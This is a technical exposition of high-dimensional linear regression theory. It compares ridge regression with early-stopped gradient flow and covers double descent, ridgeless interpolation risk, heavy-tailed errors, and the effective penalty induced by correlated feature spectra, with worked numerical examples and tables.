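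Stopping at t = 1/λ* gives at most 1.2147 times the risk of the best ridge estimate, so the ratio of the tuned early-stopping risk to the tuned ridge risk lies between 1 and 1.2147. In the simulation, the ratio was 1.0036.

The prior makes the risks comparable, but its drawback is that it also makes tuned ridge the best possible filter. Gradient flow can therefore match ridge but not beat it, which is why the lower limit is 1. Stark and Steinberger, who make the same assumption, note that their results fail if β is parallel to the leading eigenvector of Σ̂. In that case, a filter that fits the leading direction quickly and does not fit the others has an advantage, and gradient flow is closer to such a filter than ridge is.

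In practice, tuning also means trying a finite list of values. Richards, Dobriban and Rebeschini (2021), in *Comparing Classes of Estimators*, compared the first k iterates of gradient descent with ridge at k evenly spaced penalties, again under an isotropic prior. They took the best candidate from each list and measured how much its coefficient error exceeded that of ridge at λ*. If the eigenvalues of Σ̂ decay like i^(−a), this excess error can be smaller by an arbitrarily large factor for gradient descent when a < 1 and the noise is weak, and for ridge when a > 1. The ratio of the two excess errors also oscillates as λ* changes, partly because a grid point sometimes falls close to λ*. The ratio can be huge even when both methods have nearly the same total error, because it compares only the excess.

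The methods can also be compared by sample size. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*, ask how many more samples one method needs to match the other's risk, because a small change in sample size can sometimes change the risk sharply. They study stochastic gradient descent that uses each observation once. They wrote that a precise comparison with ridge was still missing, especially with both methods tuned. Whether one method beats the other therefore depends on how the settings were chosen and on whether the comparison measures error or the number of samples needed.

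### A penalty and early stopping together

Many training procedures use an explicit penalty and also stop early. Gradient flow on the ridge objective keeps the fraction

[s/(s + λ)] · [1 − exp(−t(s + λ))]

of each direction, so the two kinds of shrinkage multiply, and the penalty also speeds up convergence. Different combinations can agree in one direction and differ in another. All three settings below keep half of a direction with s = 1.

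| Penalty λ | Time t | Kept at s = 1 | Kept at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.50 | 0.909 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.952 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

Stark and Steinberger analyse ordinary gradient descent on the penalised objective, where the penalty, the step size and the number of steps can all be set. They prove that, under the isotropic prior, if λ ≥ λ* and the step size is at most 1/(s_max + λ), the risk falls at every step, so early stopping never helps. Here s_max is the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂.

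The risk in each direction is quadratic in ψ, with its minimum at ψ = λ*/(s + λ*). During training, ψ falls from 1 towards λ/(s + λ). If λ ≥ λ*, this endpoint is at or above the minimum, so ψ approaches the minimum without passing it. If λ < λ*, ψ passes the minimum at some finite time and the risk in that direction starts to rise, which gives the U-shaped curve of test error against training time.

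In general, only training to convergence with the penalty λ = λ* attains the lowest risk. Without a penalty, gradient descent can attain it only if all the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂ that matter for prediction are equal, because unequal eigenvalues need different stopping times. Stark and Steinberger conclude that explicit regularisation is necessary for statistical optimality. Their conclusion is correct for a signal with no preferred direction but does not extend to signals concentrated in a few directions.

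### The nominal penalty is only part of the shrinkage

When p > n, the λ that a user sets may be a small part of the total regularisation. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* adds a contribution from the low-variance directions of Σ to λ for ridge regression, and adds the same contribution to 1/t for gradient descent. If this contribution is 1, cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the total only from 1.10 to 1.01, so two settings that differ by a factor of ten can behave almost identically.

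This hidden shrinkage also affects whether early stopping helps. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) studies kernel gradient flow, a version of the same procedure for nonlinear prediction. In that setting, stopping at a finite time helps only if the built-in and explicit penalties together are below a critical value.

Exact risk formulas exist for both methods, but those for gradient flow are much more complex. In Cheng's analysis, a single number, the effective penalty, captures how sampling changes the shrinkage in ridge regression. Gradient flow requires a separate function of time for each population direction. The difficulty arises because random matrix theory directly describes inverses such as (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, which, by the averaging identity above, are Laplace transforms of the exponentials exp(−tΣ̂). Getting from the ridge formulas to gradient flow therefore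 requires inverting that transform, and the large-sample formula of Ali and colleagues does contain an inverse Laplace transform.

Cheng checked the formulas in simulations with 64 to 512 observations and very little noise. The best stopping time depended on the decay of the eigenvalues, the sample size and the direction of β. When the eigenvalues of Σ decayed like i^(−1.05), training to convergence was best at every sample size tried, though the formulas suggest this may change for larger samples. Cheng gives an equation that the best finite stopping time must satisfy but leaves practical stopping rules for later work.

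### What the limit removes

As λ falls to zero, λ/(s + λ) tends to zero for every s > 0 but equals 1 at s = 0. As t grows, exp(−ts) does the same. For both methods, the matrix ψ(Σ̂) therefore tends to Π, the projection onto the null space of X. The squared bias becomes βᵀΠΣΠβ, and the variance reduces to the formula that Hastie and colleagues give for the minimum-norm interpolator. Both formulas hold for any fixed β, with no prior and no λ or t to match or tune.

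The single data point x = (2, 1), y = 5 shows the convergence. Suppose there is no noise, the true coefficients are β = (1, 3), and the population again has unit variances and correlation −0.9. Neither method can learn the component of β in the null space, which is (−1, 2).

| λ = 1/t | Squared bias, ridge | Squared bias, gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.74 | 8.56 |
| 0.1 | 8.49 | 8.60 |
| 0.01 | 8.59 | 8.60 |
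| Limit | 8.60 | 8.60 |

Ridge has the smaller bias at every positive λ in the table, and in this example the bias of both methods grows towards the limit. The mismatch between Σ and Σ̂ still affects the bias in the limit. With correlation +0.9 instead of −0.9, the same unlearned vector (−1, 2) would give a squared bias of 1.4. Evaluating βᵀΠΣΠβ there still requires knowing how the null space of a random X lies relative to Σ and β, but the same calculation applies to both methods.

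## The exact error when features are uncorrelated

If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, then Σ = I, and the bias βᵀΠΣΠβ of the minimum-norm interpolator is simply the squared length of the part of β in the null space of X. When n and p are large, the whole excess risk is then close to

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1,

where r² = ‖β‖² and γ = p/n. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance.

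### Bias from the missing directions

Suppose the features are independent standard normal variables. Rotating the feature space does not change the distribution of X, so the row space of X is equally likely to point in any direction. Hastie and colleagues use this symmetry to calculate the bias. The projection of β onto the row space has the same expected squared length for every β of length r, including the p vectors of that length along the coordinate axes. The squared lengths for those p vectors sum to r² times the trace of the projection matrix. The trace equals the dimension of the row space, n, so each expected squared length is r²n/p. The remaining r²(1 − n/p) is the expected squared length of the component of β in the null space, which is the expected bias.

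With 1,000 features and 500 observations, the interpolator loses half of the squared length of β on average. As p/n grows, the bias approaches r², which is the excess risk of predicting zero for every input.

### Variance from fitting the noise

With Σ = I, the variance (σ²/n) tr(Σ̂⁺Σ) equals σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹). The i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is 1/Dᵢ², where Dᵢ is the distance from the data vector xᵢ to the span of the other n − 1 data vectors. Fitting the noise εᵢ in one response without changing the other fitted values requires changing the coefficients in a direction perpendicular to the other data vectors. A change of length ℓ in the best such direction changes the prediction at xᵢ by ℓDᵢ, so fitting εᵢ requires a change of length |εᵢ|/Dᵢ. If xᵢ nearly lies in the span of the others, a little noise causes a large change in the coefficients.

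For Gaussian features, Dᵢ² is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal variables, because the space perpendicular to the other data vectors has p − n + 1 dimensions. The reciprocal of a sum of k such squares has mean 1/(k − 2) when k > 2. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) uses this to show that the expected variance is exactly σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2. The expected variance is infinite for p = n and p = n + 1. With 500 observations and 550 features, the formula gives 10.2σ², close to the limiting value of 10σ².

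Choosing a different interpolator would not avoid this variance. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) considers the interpolator with the lowest possible risk, which cannot be computed in practice because it depends on the true β. It has no bias, but its expected excess risk is still σ²n/(p − n − 1). The variance term therefore comes from fitting noisy data exactly, and only the bias depends on choosing the minimum-norm fit.

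Hastie and colleagues prove the limiting formula for independent features with mean zero, variance one and a finite moment of some order above four, so the features need not be Gaussian. They show that the risk converges for almost every sequence of training inputs, not just on average.

### Double descent

When p < n, least squares has no bias, and its variance tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ). Take r² = 5 and σ² = 1, so that predicting zero has an excess risk of 5. The excess risk of least squares is 1 at γ = 0.5 and 9 at γ = 0.9, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Above γ = 1 it falls, to 10.45 at γ = 1.1 and 3.50 at γ = 2.

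The variance causes both the peak and the second descent. At p = n, only one direction is perpendicular to the other n − 1 data vectors, so Dᵢ² averages 1 even though ‖xᵢ‖² averages n. Each further feature adds a perpendicular dimension and raises the average of Dᵢ² by 1, so the model can fit the noise with smaller coefficients. The bias grows at the same time, but near p = n the variance falls by much more.

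The second descent does not always lead to a useful predictor. If r² ≤ σ², the limiting risk stays above r² for every γ > 1, so predicting zero is better. If r² > σ², the interpolator has lower risk than predicting zero only when γ > r²/(r² − σ²), which is 1.25 in the example. Its lowest risk beyond p = n is 2rσ − σ², at γ = r/(r − σ). In the example, the risk reaches this minimum of 3.47 at γ = 1.81, then rises towards 5.

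These curves hold r² fixed while γ changes, so they do not describe adding useful features to a given problem. It is more natural to read them as varying the number of observations while the number of features stays fixed. On this reading, more data can make predictions worse. With 1,000 features, going from 500 observations to 909 raises the risk from 3.50 to 10.45.

Patil, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating multiple descents*, propose fitting the model to random subsamples of different sizes and choosing the size with the lowest error on held-out data. This remedy works for many prediction methods. They prove that its limiting risk is no higher than the original method's lowest risk at the current γ or any larger one. In the example with 909 observations, fitting to about 553 of them would reduce the risk from 10.45 to 3.47. A ridge penalty reduces the risk further and uses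 all the data.

### Comparison with the best ridge penalty

Under an isotropic prior, ridge with penalty λ* = γσ²/r² minimises ψ²/λ* + (1 − ψ)²/s in every sample direction, where ψ is the unlearned fraction of the signal and s is the eigenvalue of Σ̂ in that direction. The minimum is 1/(s + λ*), so the lowest risk is σ²γ times the average of 1/(s + λ*) over all p eigenvalues of Σ̂, including the zeros.

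As n and p grow, the eigenvalues of Σ̂ settle into a fixed distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the average of 1/(s + λ) tends to a number m(−λ). The function m is the Stieltjes transform of that law. For a given λ > 0, the value m = m(−λ) is the positive solution of

γλm² + (1 − γ + λ)m = 1,

and the limiting risk of the best ridge estimate is σ²γ m(−λ*). At γ = 2 in the example, λ* is 0.4, so the equation is 0.8m² − 0.6m = 1. Its positive solution is m = 1.554, which gives a risk of 3.11.

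When Σ = I, the prior is not essential, because the random inputs also have no preferred direction. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) shows that for Gaussian features the same λ* minimises the expected risk for every fixed β of length r, at any n and p. Dicker (2016) had already derived limiting formulas for Gaussian features in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, and Dobriban and Wager (2015) treated general covariances under an isotropic prior in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*.

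The table uses r² = 5 and σ² = 1 throughout. For γ below 1, "ridgeless" means ordinary least squares.

| γ | Ridgeless bias | Ridgeless variance | Ridgeless risk | Best penalty λ* | Best ridge risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0.18 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 0.22 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 0.40 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 2.00 | 4.59 |

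Whenever there is noise, the optimal penalty λ* is positive and gives a lower error than the ridgeless limit at every γ. The reduction is very large near p = n. At γ = 1.1, the optimal penalty raises the bias from 0.45 to 1.31 but cuts the variance from 10 to 0.67.

At γ = 10 the penalty hardly matters because, as Mattsson, Zachariah and Stoica explain in a 2023 lecture note, neither ridge nor ridgeless regression can recover the signal in the null space. That lost signal adds 4.50 to the risk, so even a perfect penalty could remove at most the 0.11 that comes from noise. For large γ, the ridgeless risk exceeds the optimal ridge risk by roughly σ⁴/((r² + σ²)γ). Interpolation still does poorly here, since both methods are only slightly better than predicting zero.

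No other method does much better than tuned ridge in this setting. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) notes that with Gaussian noise and an isotropic Gaussian prior, the tuned ridge estimate is the posterior mean, so no estimator has a lower average squared error. Dicker proves that, without a prior, ridge attains the lowest possible worst-case risk over all β of a given length as n and p grow in proportion.

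Tuned ridge also has no double descent in the number of observations. Nakkiran and colleagues write its expected excess risk for Gaussian features as the average over X of

Σⱼ σ²/(dⱼ² + pσ²/r²),

where the sum has p terms and dⱼ is zero for j > n. Adding an observation cannot lower any singular value of X, so no term in the sum can rise. They prove the same for penalties above the optimum, but they also construct a counterexample with non-Gaussian features and noise whose variance depends on the input. There, tuned ridge can get worse with more data.

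In practice λ* is unknown because it depends on r²/σ². Under an isotropic prior, Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from a fit to the others, gives the same limiting risk as using λ*. This result requires searching a range of positive penalties that includes λ*.

### What the ridgeless formula simplifies and exaggerates

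The ridgeless formula keeps signal and noise in separate terms, so one can see at once how each affects the risk. The ridge formula mixes them. Writing R for the best ridge risk and eliminating m from the quadratic gives

R = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²(r²/R − 1).

For γ > 1, the first term is the ridgeless bias. The second term, which depends on R itself, replaces the ridgeless variance σ²/(γ − 1). At γ = 1, the ridgeless risk is infinite, but the equation reduces to R(R + σ²) = r²σ², which gives R = 1.79 in the example. Having as many features as observations therefore makes the risk infinite only when there is no penalty.

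p = n remains an important threshold when the signal is strong. With r² = 500 and σ² = 1, the risk of optimally tuned ridge is about 1.0 at γ = 0.5, 21.9 at γ = 1 and 251 at γ = 2. Below the threshold the data determine all of β, and above it they leave a growing share undetermined. Dobriban and Wager show that strong signals also produce a sharp transition at γ = 1 when features are correlated. The ridgeless formula correctly places the transition at γ = 1, but its risk spikes there, while the risk of tuned ridge rises steadily.

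The advantage of a positive penalty depends on the features being uncorrelated. Hastie and colleagues also study a latent-space model, in which many features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. In that model, the best penalty tends to zero when p is much larger than n.

### When extra features carry signal

In the model so far, all the signal lies in the features that the regression uses. Hastie and colleagues also consider a misspecified model, in which the response depends on further features that the regression leaves out. If all the features are independent, the omitted ones act as extra noise. Suppose that the p included features carry a share f of the total signal r². The remaining r²(1 − f) adds to the noise variance and is also an error that no choice of coefficients can remove. For γ > 1 the limiting risk is

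r²(1 − f) + r²f(1 − 1/γ) + (σ² + r²(1 − f))/(γ − 1).

Adding features now has a benefit, because f grows with γ. Hastie and colleagues model this growth as f = 1 − (1 + γ)^(−a), where a larger a means that the first features capture more of the signal. With r² = 5, σ² = 1 and a = 2, the lowest risk for p < n is about 4.59, at γ = 0.22. The lowest risk for p > n is 4.09, at γ = 2.8, so the best unpenalised model has nearly three times as many features as observations. With a = 5, the best model has p < n, with a risk of 2.22 at γ = 0.4, compared with a minimum of 3.52 for p > n. Whether the global minimum lies beyond p = n therefore depends on how quickly f grows with γ.

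Belkin and colleagues show the same dependence in a finite example with 100 features, 40 observations, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. If the regression adds features in random order, the excess risk starts at 1 with no features, is infinite near 40 features and falls to 0.63 with all 100. If it instead follows a "prescient" order, with the most important features first, and the squared coefficients fall like 1/j², their formula gives an excess risk of 0.08 for the first 14 features. Using every feature therefore makes sense in this example only when it is not known which ones matter.

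Adding a ridge penalty changes the best model size again. For a = 2, the ridge risk at the best penalty is lowest close to γ = 1, at about 3.24, compared with 4.09 for the best unpenalised model. So p = n, which is a size to avoid without a penalty, is about the best choice when the penalty is well chosen.

This optimum arises because later features carry less and less signal while the bias from missed directions keeps growing. Nakkiran and colleagues instead project the inputs onto a random subspace and vary its dimension, so each added dimension carries an equal share of the signal on average. In that model, increasing the dimension never makes tuned ridge worse.

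### Rare but very large errors

The limiting formulas describe the typical error for large n and p, but an unlucky set of training inputs can produce a far larger one. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, study how often this happens. They hold X fixed, average over the noise and over an isotropic prior on β, and ask how the resulting risk varies from one X to another. For fixed n and p, the probability that the ridgeless risk exceeds its bias by more than x falls off in proportion to

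x^(−(|p − n| + 1)/2)

for large x. This is a heavy tail, since it decays like a power of x instead of exponentially.

The cause is again a data vector that nearly lies in the span of the others, which gives Σ̂ one very small positive eigenvalue. Let Dᵢ be the distance from the i-th data vector to the span of the others. For p ≥ n, the space perpendicular to that span has p − n + 1 dimensions, so the probability that Dᵢ is below a small number a is proportional to a^(p − n + 1). The variance contains the term σ²/Dᵢ², which exceeds x when Dᵢ is below σ/√x. For large x, the probability of this is therefore proportional to x^(−(p − n + 1)/2).

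At p = n and p = n + 1 the exponents are 1/2 and 1, which is why the mean is infinite there. At p = n + 2 the exponent is 3/2, so the mean is finite, but an excess ten times as large is only about 32 times less likely. Zhu and Lu checked the exponents in simulations with n = 6 and 200,000 random matrices for each setting. For Gaussian entries and p − n equal to 0, 1, 3 and 5, the estimated exponents were 0.495, 1.014, 2.105 and 3.290, against predictions of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. In the most extreme cases, the smallest eigenvalue accounted for almost all of the variance.

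Zhu and Lu prove that when p > n, every exact linear fit has a tail at least this heavy, because it has to reproduce the noise in the row space.

A positive penalty removes the tail because it bounds the variance for any training inputs. The ridge variance along a direction with eigenvalue s is (σ²/n) · s/(s + λ)², which is at most σ²/(4nλ). At most n directions have a nonzero eigenvalue, so the total variance is at most σ²/(4λ). In the earlier example at γ = 1.1, with λ = 0.22, this bound is 1.14. The bias cannot exceed r² = 5, so the ridge risk never exceeds 6.14.

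The difference persists when n and p grow together, although large errors become very rare for both methods. The probability that the ridgeless risk exceeds its limit by a fixed amount shrinks roughly like exp(−½|γ − 1| n log n), while for ridge it shrinks at least as fast as exp(−cn²) for some positive constant c. The heavy tail therefore matters mainly when p is close to n. With 500 observations and 1,000 features, the tail exponent for fixed n and p is 250.5, so extreme errors are practically impossible even without a penalty.

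## Correlated features and the penalty hidden in the spectrum

When features are correlated, the eigenvalues s_i of Σ are unequal, and the error depends on which directions carry the signal. In many datasets, a few directions have large variance and a long tail of others have very little. If p > n, the tail shrinks the coefficients in the high-variance directions much as a ridge penalty would, even at λ = 0. This effect is easiest to see when someone adds the low-variance features on purpose.

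### Adding noise features

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2018) proved in *Optimal ridge penalty for real-world high-dimensional data can be zero or negative* that adding very many weak noise features to X makes the minimum-norm interpolator act like ridge. To reproduce a penalty λ, let E be an n × q matrix of independent entries with mean zero and variance nλ/q. Each diagonal entry of EEᵀ is a sum of q squares, each with mean nλ/q, so it tends to nλ as q grows. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of q products with mean zero and has variance (nλ)²/q, so it tends to zero. EEᵀ therefore tends to nλI, and the coefficients on the original features, Xᵀ(XXᵀ + EEᵀ)⁻¹y, tend to the ridge estimate. The theorem requires the added features to be independent of one another, but not of X or y.

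The enlarged model fits the training data exactly and ridge does not, so the added features must account for the difference. Let a = (XXᵀ + EEᵀ)⁻¹y. The added features contribute EEᵀa to the fitted values, which tends to the ridge residual nλa as q → ∞. For a new observation with fresh noise features e₀, they contribute (Ee₀)ᵀa to the prediction. The entries of Ee₀ again have mean zero and variance (nλ)²/q, so this contribution tends to zero.

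Kobak and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 64 observations and 50 correlated features, where the best penalty was nλ = 31, or λ ≈ 0.48. They added q noise features, each with variance 31/q, for q up to 400. The error rose as the total number of features approached 64, then fell, and was very close to the ridge error by about q = 200. The two errors were close even though EEᵀ is still far from a multiple of the identity at q = 200, where its eigenvalues range from roughly 0.2 to 2.5 times nλ.

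In a second version, Kobak and colleagues fixed the variance of the added features at 1, so each new feature increased the shrinkage. The error was lowest at a certain number of features, beyond which the shrinkage was too strong and the best explicit penalty became negative. The idea that noise in the features acts as a ridge term is older. Hastie and colleagues trace it to Webb (1994) and Bishop (1995).

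### The effective penalty

In real data, every feature direction may carry some signal, and each also contributes to the shrinkage of the others, so the columns do not divide neatly into useful ones and noise. A single number κ, the effective penalty, accounts for all of this.

Suppose the features are x = Σ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are independent with mean zero and variance one. In the basis of principal directions, the i-th column of X is √s_i w_i, where w_i has n independent entries of variance one, so XXᵀ = Σ_i s_i w_i w_iᵀ. Let G = (XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹ and define κ = 1/tr(G). Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, uses the large-sample limit of κ. An equation for κ follows heuristically in three steps.

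1. The product of G and its inverse is the identity, which has trace n. Therefore n = Σ_i s_i w_iᵀGw_i + nλ/κ.
2. Let G_i be the same inverse computed without direction i, and let h_i = w_iᵀG_iw_i. The formula for the inverse after a rank-one change gives w_iᵀGw_i = h_i/(1 + s_ih_i).
3. Since w_i is independent of G_i, the mean of h_i is tr(G_i). For large n, h_i is close to this mean, and leaving out one direction among many barely changes the trace. So h_i is close to 1/κ, and s_i w_iᵀGw_i is close to s_i/(s_i + κ).

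Putting the third result into the first and multiplying by κ/n gives

κ = λ + (κ/n) Σ_i s_i/(s_i + κ).

The same calculation shows why κ can be called a penalty. The ridge estimate of the coefficient in direction i is √s_i w_iᵀGy. The part that comes from the true coefficient β_i is s_i w_iᵀGw_i β_i, which is approximately β_i s_i/(s_i + κ). The factor s_i/(s_i + κ) is the ridge filter with the population variance s_i in place of a sample eigenvalue and κ in place of λ.

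The sum in the equation is df1, the first of two measures of the degrees of freedom. The second, df2, is the sum of the squares of the same fractions. At λ = 0 and for p > n, the equation becomes df1 = n:

Σ_i s_i/(s_i + κ) = n.

If every s_i is positive, the left side falls steadily from p at κ = 0 towards zero as κ grows. If p > n, there is therefore exactly one positive solution, which κ approaches as λ goes to zero. If p ≤ n, there is none, and κ goes to zero along with λ. Bach calls the excess of κ over λ "self-induced" regularisation and shows that at λ = 0 it is at most γ − 1 times the average variance of the features, with equality when they are uncorrelated and have equal variances. For a given total variance, correlation can therefore only lower the hidden penalty.

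A positive λ gives a unique κ as well. *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) rewrites the equation as λ = κ(1 − df1/n) and differentiates it, which gives

dλ/dκ = 1 − df2/n.

On the relevant range, df1 is at most n and df2 is smaller than df1, so the slope is positive. A small increase in the nominal penalty λ therefore raises κ by 1/(1 − df2/n) times as much.

### Bias and variance for a general covariance

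For large n, the two parts of the excess risk are close to

bias = κ² Σ_i s_iβ_i²/(s_i + κ)² ÷ (1 − df2/n),

variance = σ² (df2/n)/(1 − df2/n).

These formulas hold for ridge at any λ > 0 and, when p > n, in the ridgeless limit. The nominal penalty λ enters them only through κ.

The numerator of the bias is what one would expect if each direction kept s_i/(s_i + κ) of its coefficient and lost the rest. The denominator comes from interference between directions. The estimate in direction i also contains terms from every other β_j, which average to zero but together act as additional noise.

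Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, make this precise with an equivalent problem in which one observes each direction separately:

y_i = √s_i β_i + ω g_i/√n,

where the g_i are independent standard normal variables. Ridge with penalty κ then gives the estimate √s_i y_i/(s_i + κ). Write B for the numerator of the bias formula. The excess risk in this problem is

R = B + ω² df2/n.

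The noise level must satisfy ω² = σ² + R, the full test error of the original problem, because errors in the other directions disturb each estimate just as the noise does. Substituting this and solving for R gives (B + σ² df2/n)/(1 − df2/n), the sum of the two formulas above.

Cheng and Montanari call it "somewhat surprising" that this simpler problem emerges. Multiplying the responses by Σ^(−1/2)Xᵀ/n gives a similar-looking vector with the wrong noise level, because the correct ω depends on λ. Other methods lead to the same formulas. For example, Subramonian and Dohmatob (2025), in *auto-fpt*, recovered them with a program that derives such limits symbolically for Gaussian random matrices.

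We can check these formulas on uncorrelated features, where every s_i is 1. The equation at λ = 0 is then p/(1 + κ) = n, so κ = γ − 1. This gives df2 = p/γ² = n/γ, and 1 − df2/n = 1 − 1/γ. The bias is r²(1 − 1/γ)²/(1 − 1/γ) = r²(1 − 1/γ), and the variance is σ²/(γ − 1). Both agree with the direct calculation.

The bias also simplifies for any Σ if β has no preferred direction. Each β_i² then averages r²/p, and the numerator of the bias becomes (r²κ/p)(df1 − df2). At λ = 0, where df1 = n, the whole bias is r²κ/γ. For positive λ, let κ′ be the derivative of κ with respect to λ, which equals 1/(1 − df2/n). The excess risk is then

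(r²/γ)(κ − λκ′) + σ²(κ′ − 1).

The derivative of the risk with respect to λ is κ″(σ² − λr²/γ). A larger λ raises κ and lowers df2, so κ′ decreases and κ″ is negative. The risk therefore falls until λ = γσ²/r² and rises afterwards, whatever the covariance. This is the same optimal penalty λ* as before, and the risk at λ* is r²κ/γ − σ². In the uncorrelated example with γ = 2, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, κ is 1.643 at λ* = 0.4, which gives the same risk of 3.11.

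### An example with two levels of variance

Take 100 observations, ten strong directions with variance 10 and a thousand weak directions with variance 0.1. At λ = 0 the equation for κ is

10 · 10/(10 + κ) + 1,000 · 0.1/(0.1 + κ) = 100.

The solution is exactly κ = 1, because the two terms are then 9.09 and 90.91, which sum to n = 100. Dividing each term by n gives its share of the hidden penalty, which is 0.09 for the strong directions and 0.91 for the weak ones.

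A strong direction keeps 10/11 of its coefficient and a weak one keeps 1/11. The second measure of degrees of freedom is

df2 = 10 · (10/11)² + 1,000 · (1/11)² = 16.53,

with half of the total from each group. The variance is therefore 0.1653σ²/0.8347, or 0.198σ². For the bias, call s_iβ_i² the signal energy of direction i, which is the variance that it contributes to the response. The bias is 1/101 of the energy in the strong directions, or about 1 per cent, plus 100/101 of the energy in the weak ones, or about 99 per cent.

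A signal with energy 10σ² gives an excess risk of 0.297σ² if it lies entirely in the strong directions, and 10.1σ², slightly worse than predicting zero, if it lies entirely in the weak ones. The data, noise level and number of parameters are the same in both cases. With uncorrelated features and the same ratio of p to n, the fit would lose 90 per cent of the signal energy whichever directions the signal was in.

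The hidden penalty depends on the number of weak directions. The table varies this number while keeping n, the ten strong directions and the variance of each weak direction fixed. The last column assumes a signal energy of 10σ², all in the strong directions.

| Weak directions | κ | Variance ÷ σ² | Strong signal lost | Weak signal lost | Excess risk ÷ σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.011 | 10.1 | 0.001% | 11% | 10.1 |
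| 300 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.08% | 77% | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.0% | 99% | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 0.03 | 27% | 101% | 2.7 |

With 100 weak directions, p is only slightly larger than n, so the hidden penalty is tiny and the variance is large, as it is for uncorrelated features near p = n. With 10,000, the variance almost disappears, but κ exceeds the variance of the strong directions and the fit loses more than a quarter of their signal. The loss of 101 per cent in the last row is possible because unlearned weak signal acts as noise in the strong directions. Someone who knew which ten directions mattered could use ordinary least squares on those alone, with an excess risk of about 0.11σ². With 1,000 weak directions, the fit does fairly well without that knowledge, but only because their number and variance happen to suit the problem.

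An explicit penalty adds to the implicit penalty from the spectrum. With a thousand weak directions, setting λ = 0.1 raises κ from 1 to about 1.12, while λ = 0.01 raises it to only 1.012.

### What is tractable in the limit

The ridgeless limit simplifies the theory. Ridge regression with a vanishing penalty and gradient flow run to convergence from zero give the same estimator, which is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y when X has full row rank. Its risk depends on one unknown number, κ, and the equation for κ contains only n and the eigenvalues of Σ.

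For simple spectra the equation has an explicit solution. If Σ has m distinct eigenvalues, clearing the denominators at λ = 0 leaves a polynomial equation of degree m. With a positive penalty the degree is m + 1. Uncorrelated features of equal variance therefore give a linear equation in the limit and a quadratic one for ridge. The two-level example gives the quadratic

κ² + 8.1κ − 9.1 = 0,

whose only positive root is 1, while any positive λ would make it a cubic.

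Power laws also have a good approximate solution. For infinitely many features with s_i = i^(−α) and α > 1, replacing the sum by an integral gives

κ ≈ [π/(nα sin(π/α))]^α.

At α = 2 and n = 100, the hidden penalty is about 0.00025, or 2.5 times the hundredth eigenvalue. It shrinks like n^(−α) as n grows. Bach notes that the assumptions behind his formal results exclude this spectrum, though simulations matched the formulas. Cheng and Montanari had already covered such spectra rigorously.

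Subramonian and Dohmatob point out that the equations have no analytic solution for a general covariance. This matters little in practice, because df1 falls steadily as κ grows, so a computer can find the root by bisection.

A more serious limitation is that the formulas require Σ and β, which nobody knows in practice. One can sometimes estimate both from a much larger dataset. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, did so with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They used kernel regression, which fits a linear model to a very large set of nonlinear features without computing them individually. They estimated the eigenvalues and coefficients from 25,000 images, then predicted the test error at λ = 0 for training sets of 2 to 20,000 images. The predictions followed the measured errors closely for all three kernels they tried.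 This is good evidence that the formulas describe real data, even though its features do not have independent entries z. However, this method cannot predict the error from a small training set alone.

### What becomes harder without a penalty

Taking λ to 0 simplifies the formulas but makes them harder to prove. For λ > 0, every eigenvalue of G = (XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹ is at most 1/(nλ), whatever the data. At λ = 0 the largest eigenvalue is 1/(n s_min), where s_min is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ̂, and it can be arbitrarily large.

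The difficulty arises in the third step of the derivation of κ, which replaces h_i = w_iᵀG_iw_i by its mean, tr(G_i). For Gaussian features the variance of h_i is 2 tr(G_i²). If the n eigenvalues of G_i are of similar size, the standard deviation is smaller than the mean by a factor of order √n, so the replacement is accurate. But if XXᵀ has one eigenvalue very close to zero, a single huge eigenvalue dominates G_i, and the standard deviation of h_i is about 1.4 times its mean, however large n is. A proof for the ridgeless case therefore has to show that very small eigenvalues are unlikely.

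Hastie and colleagues do this by assuming that the smallest eigenvalue of Σ stays above a positive constant and that p/n stays away from 1. They then prove that, with high probability, the actual bias and variance differ from the formulas by at most a constant times n^(−1/7). For a fixed positive penalty, their bound is of order n^(−1/2), apart from an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Halving the ridgeless bound therefore takes 128 times as many observations, compared with about four times as many for the ridge bound.

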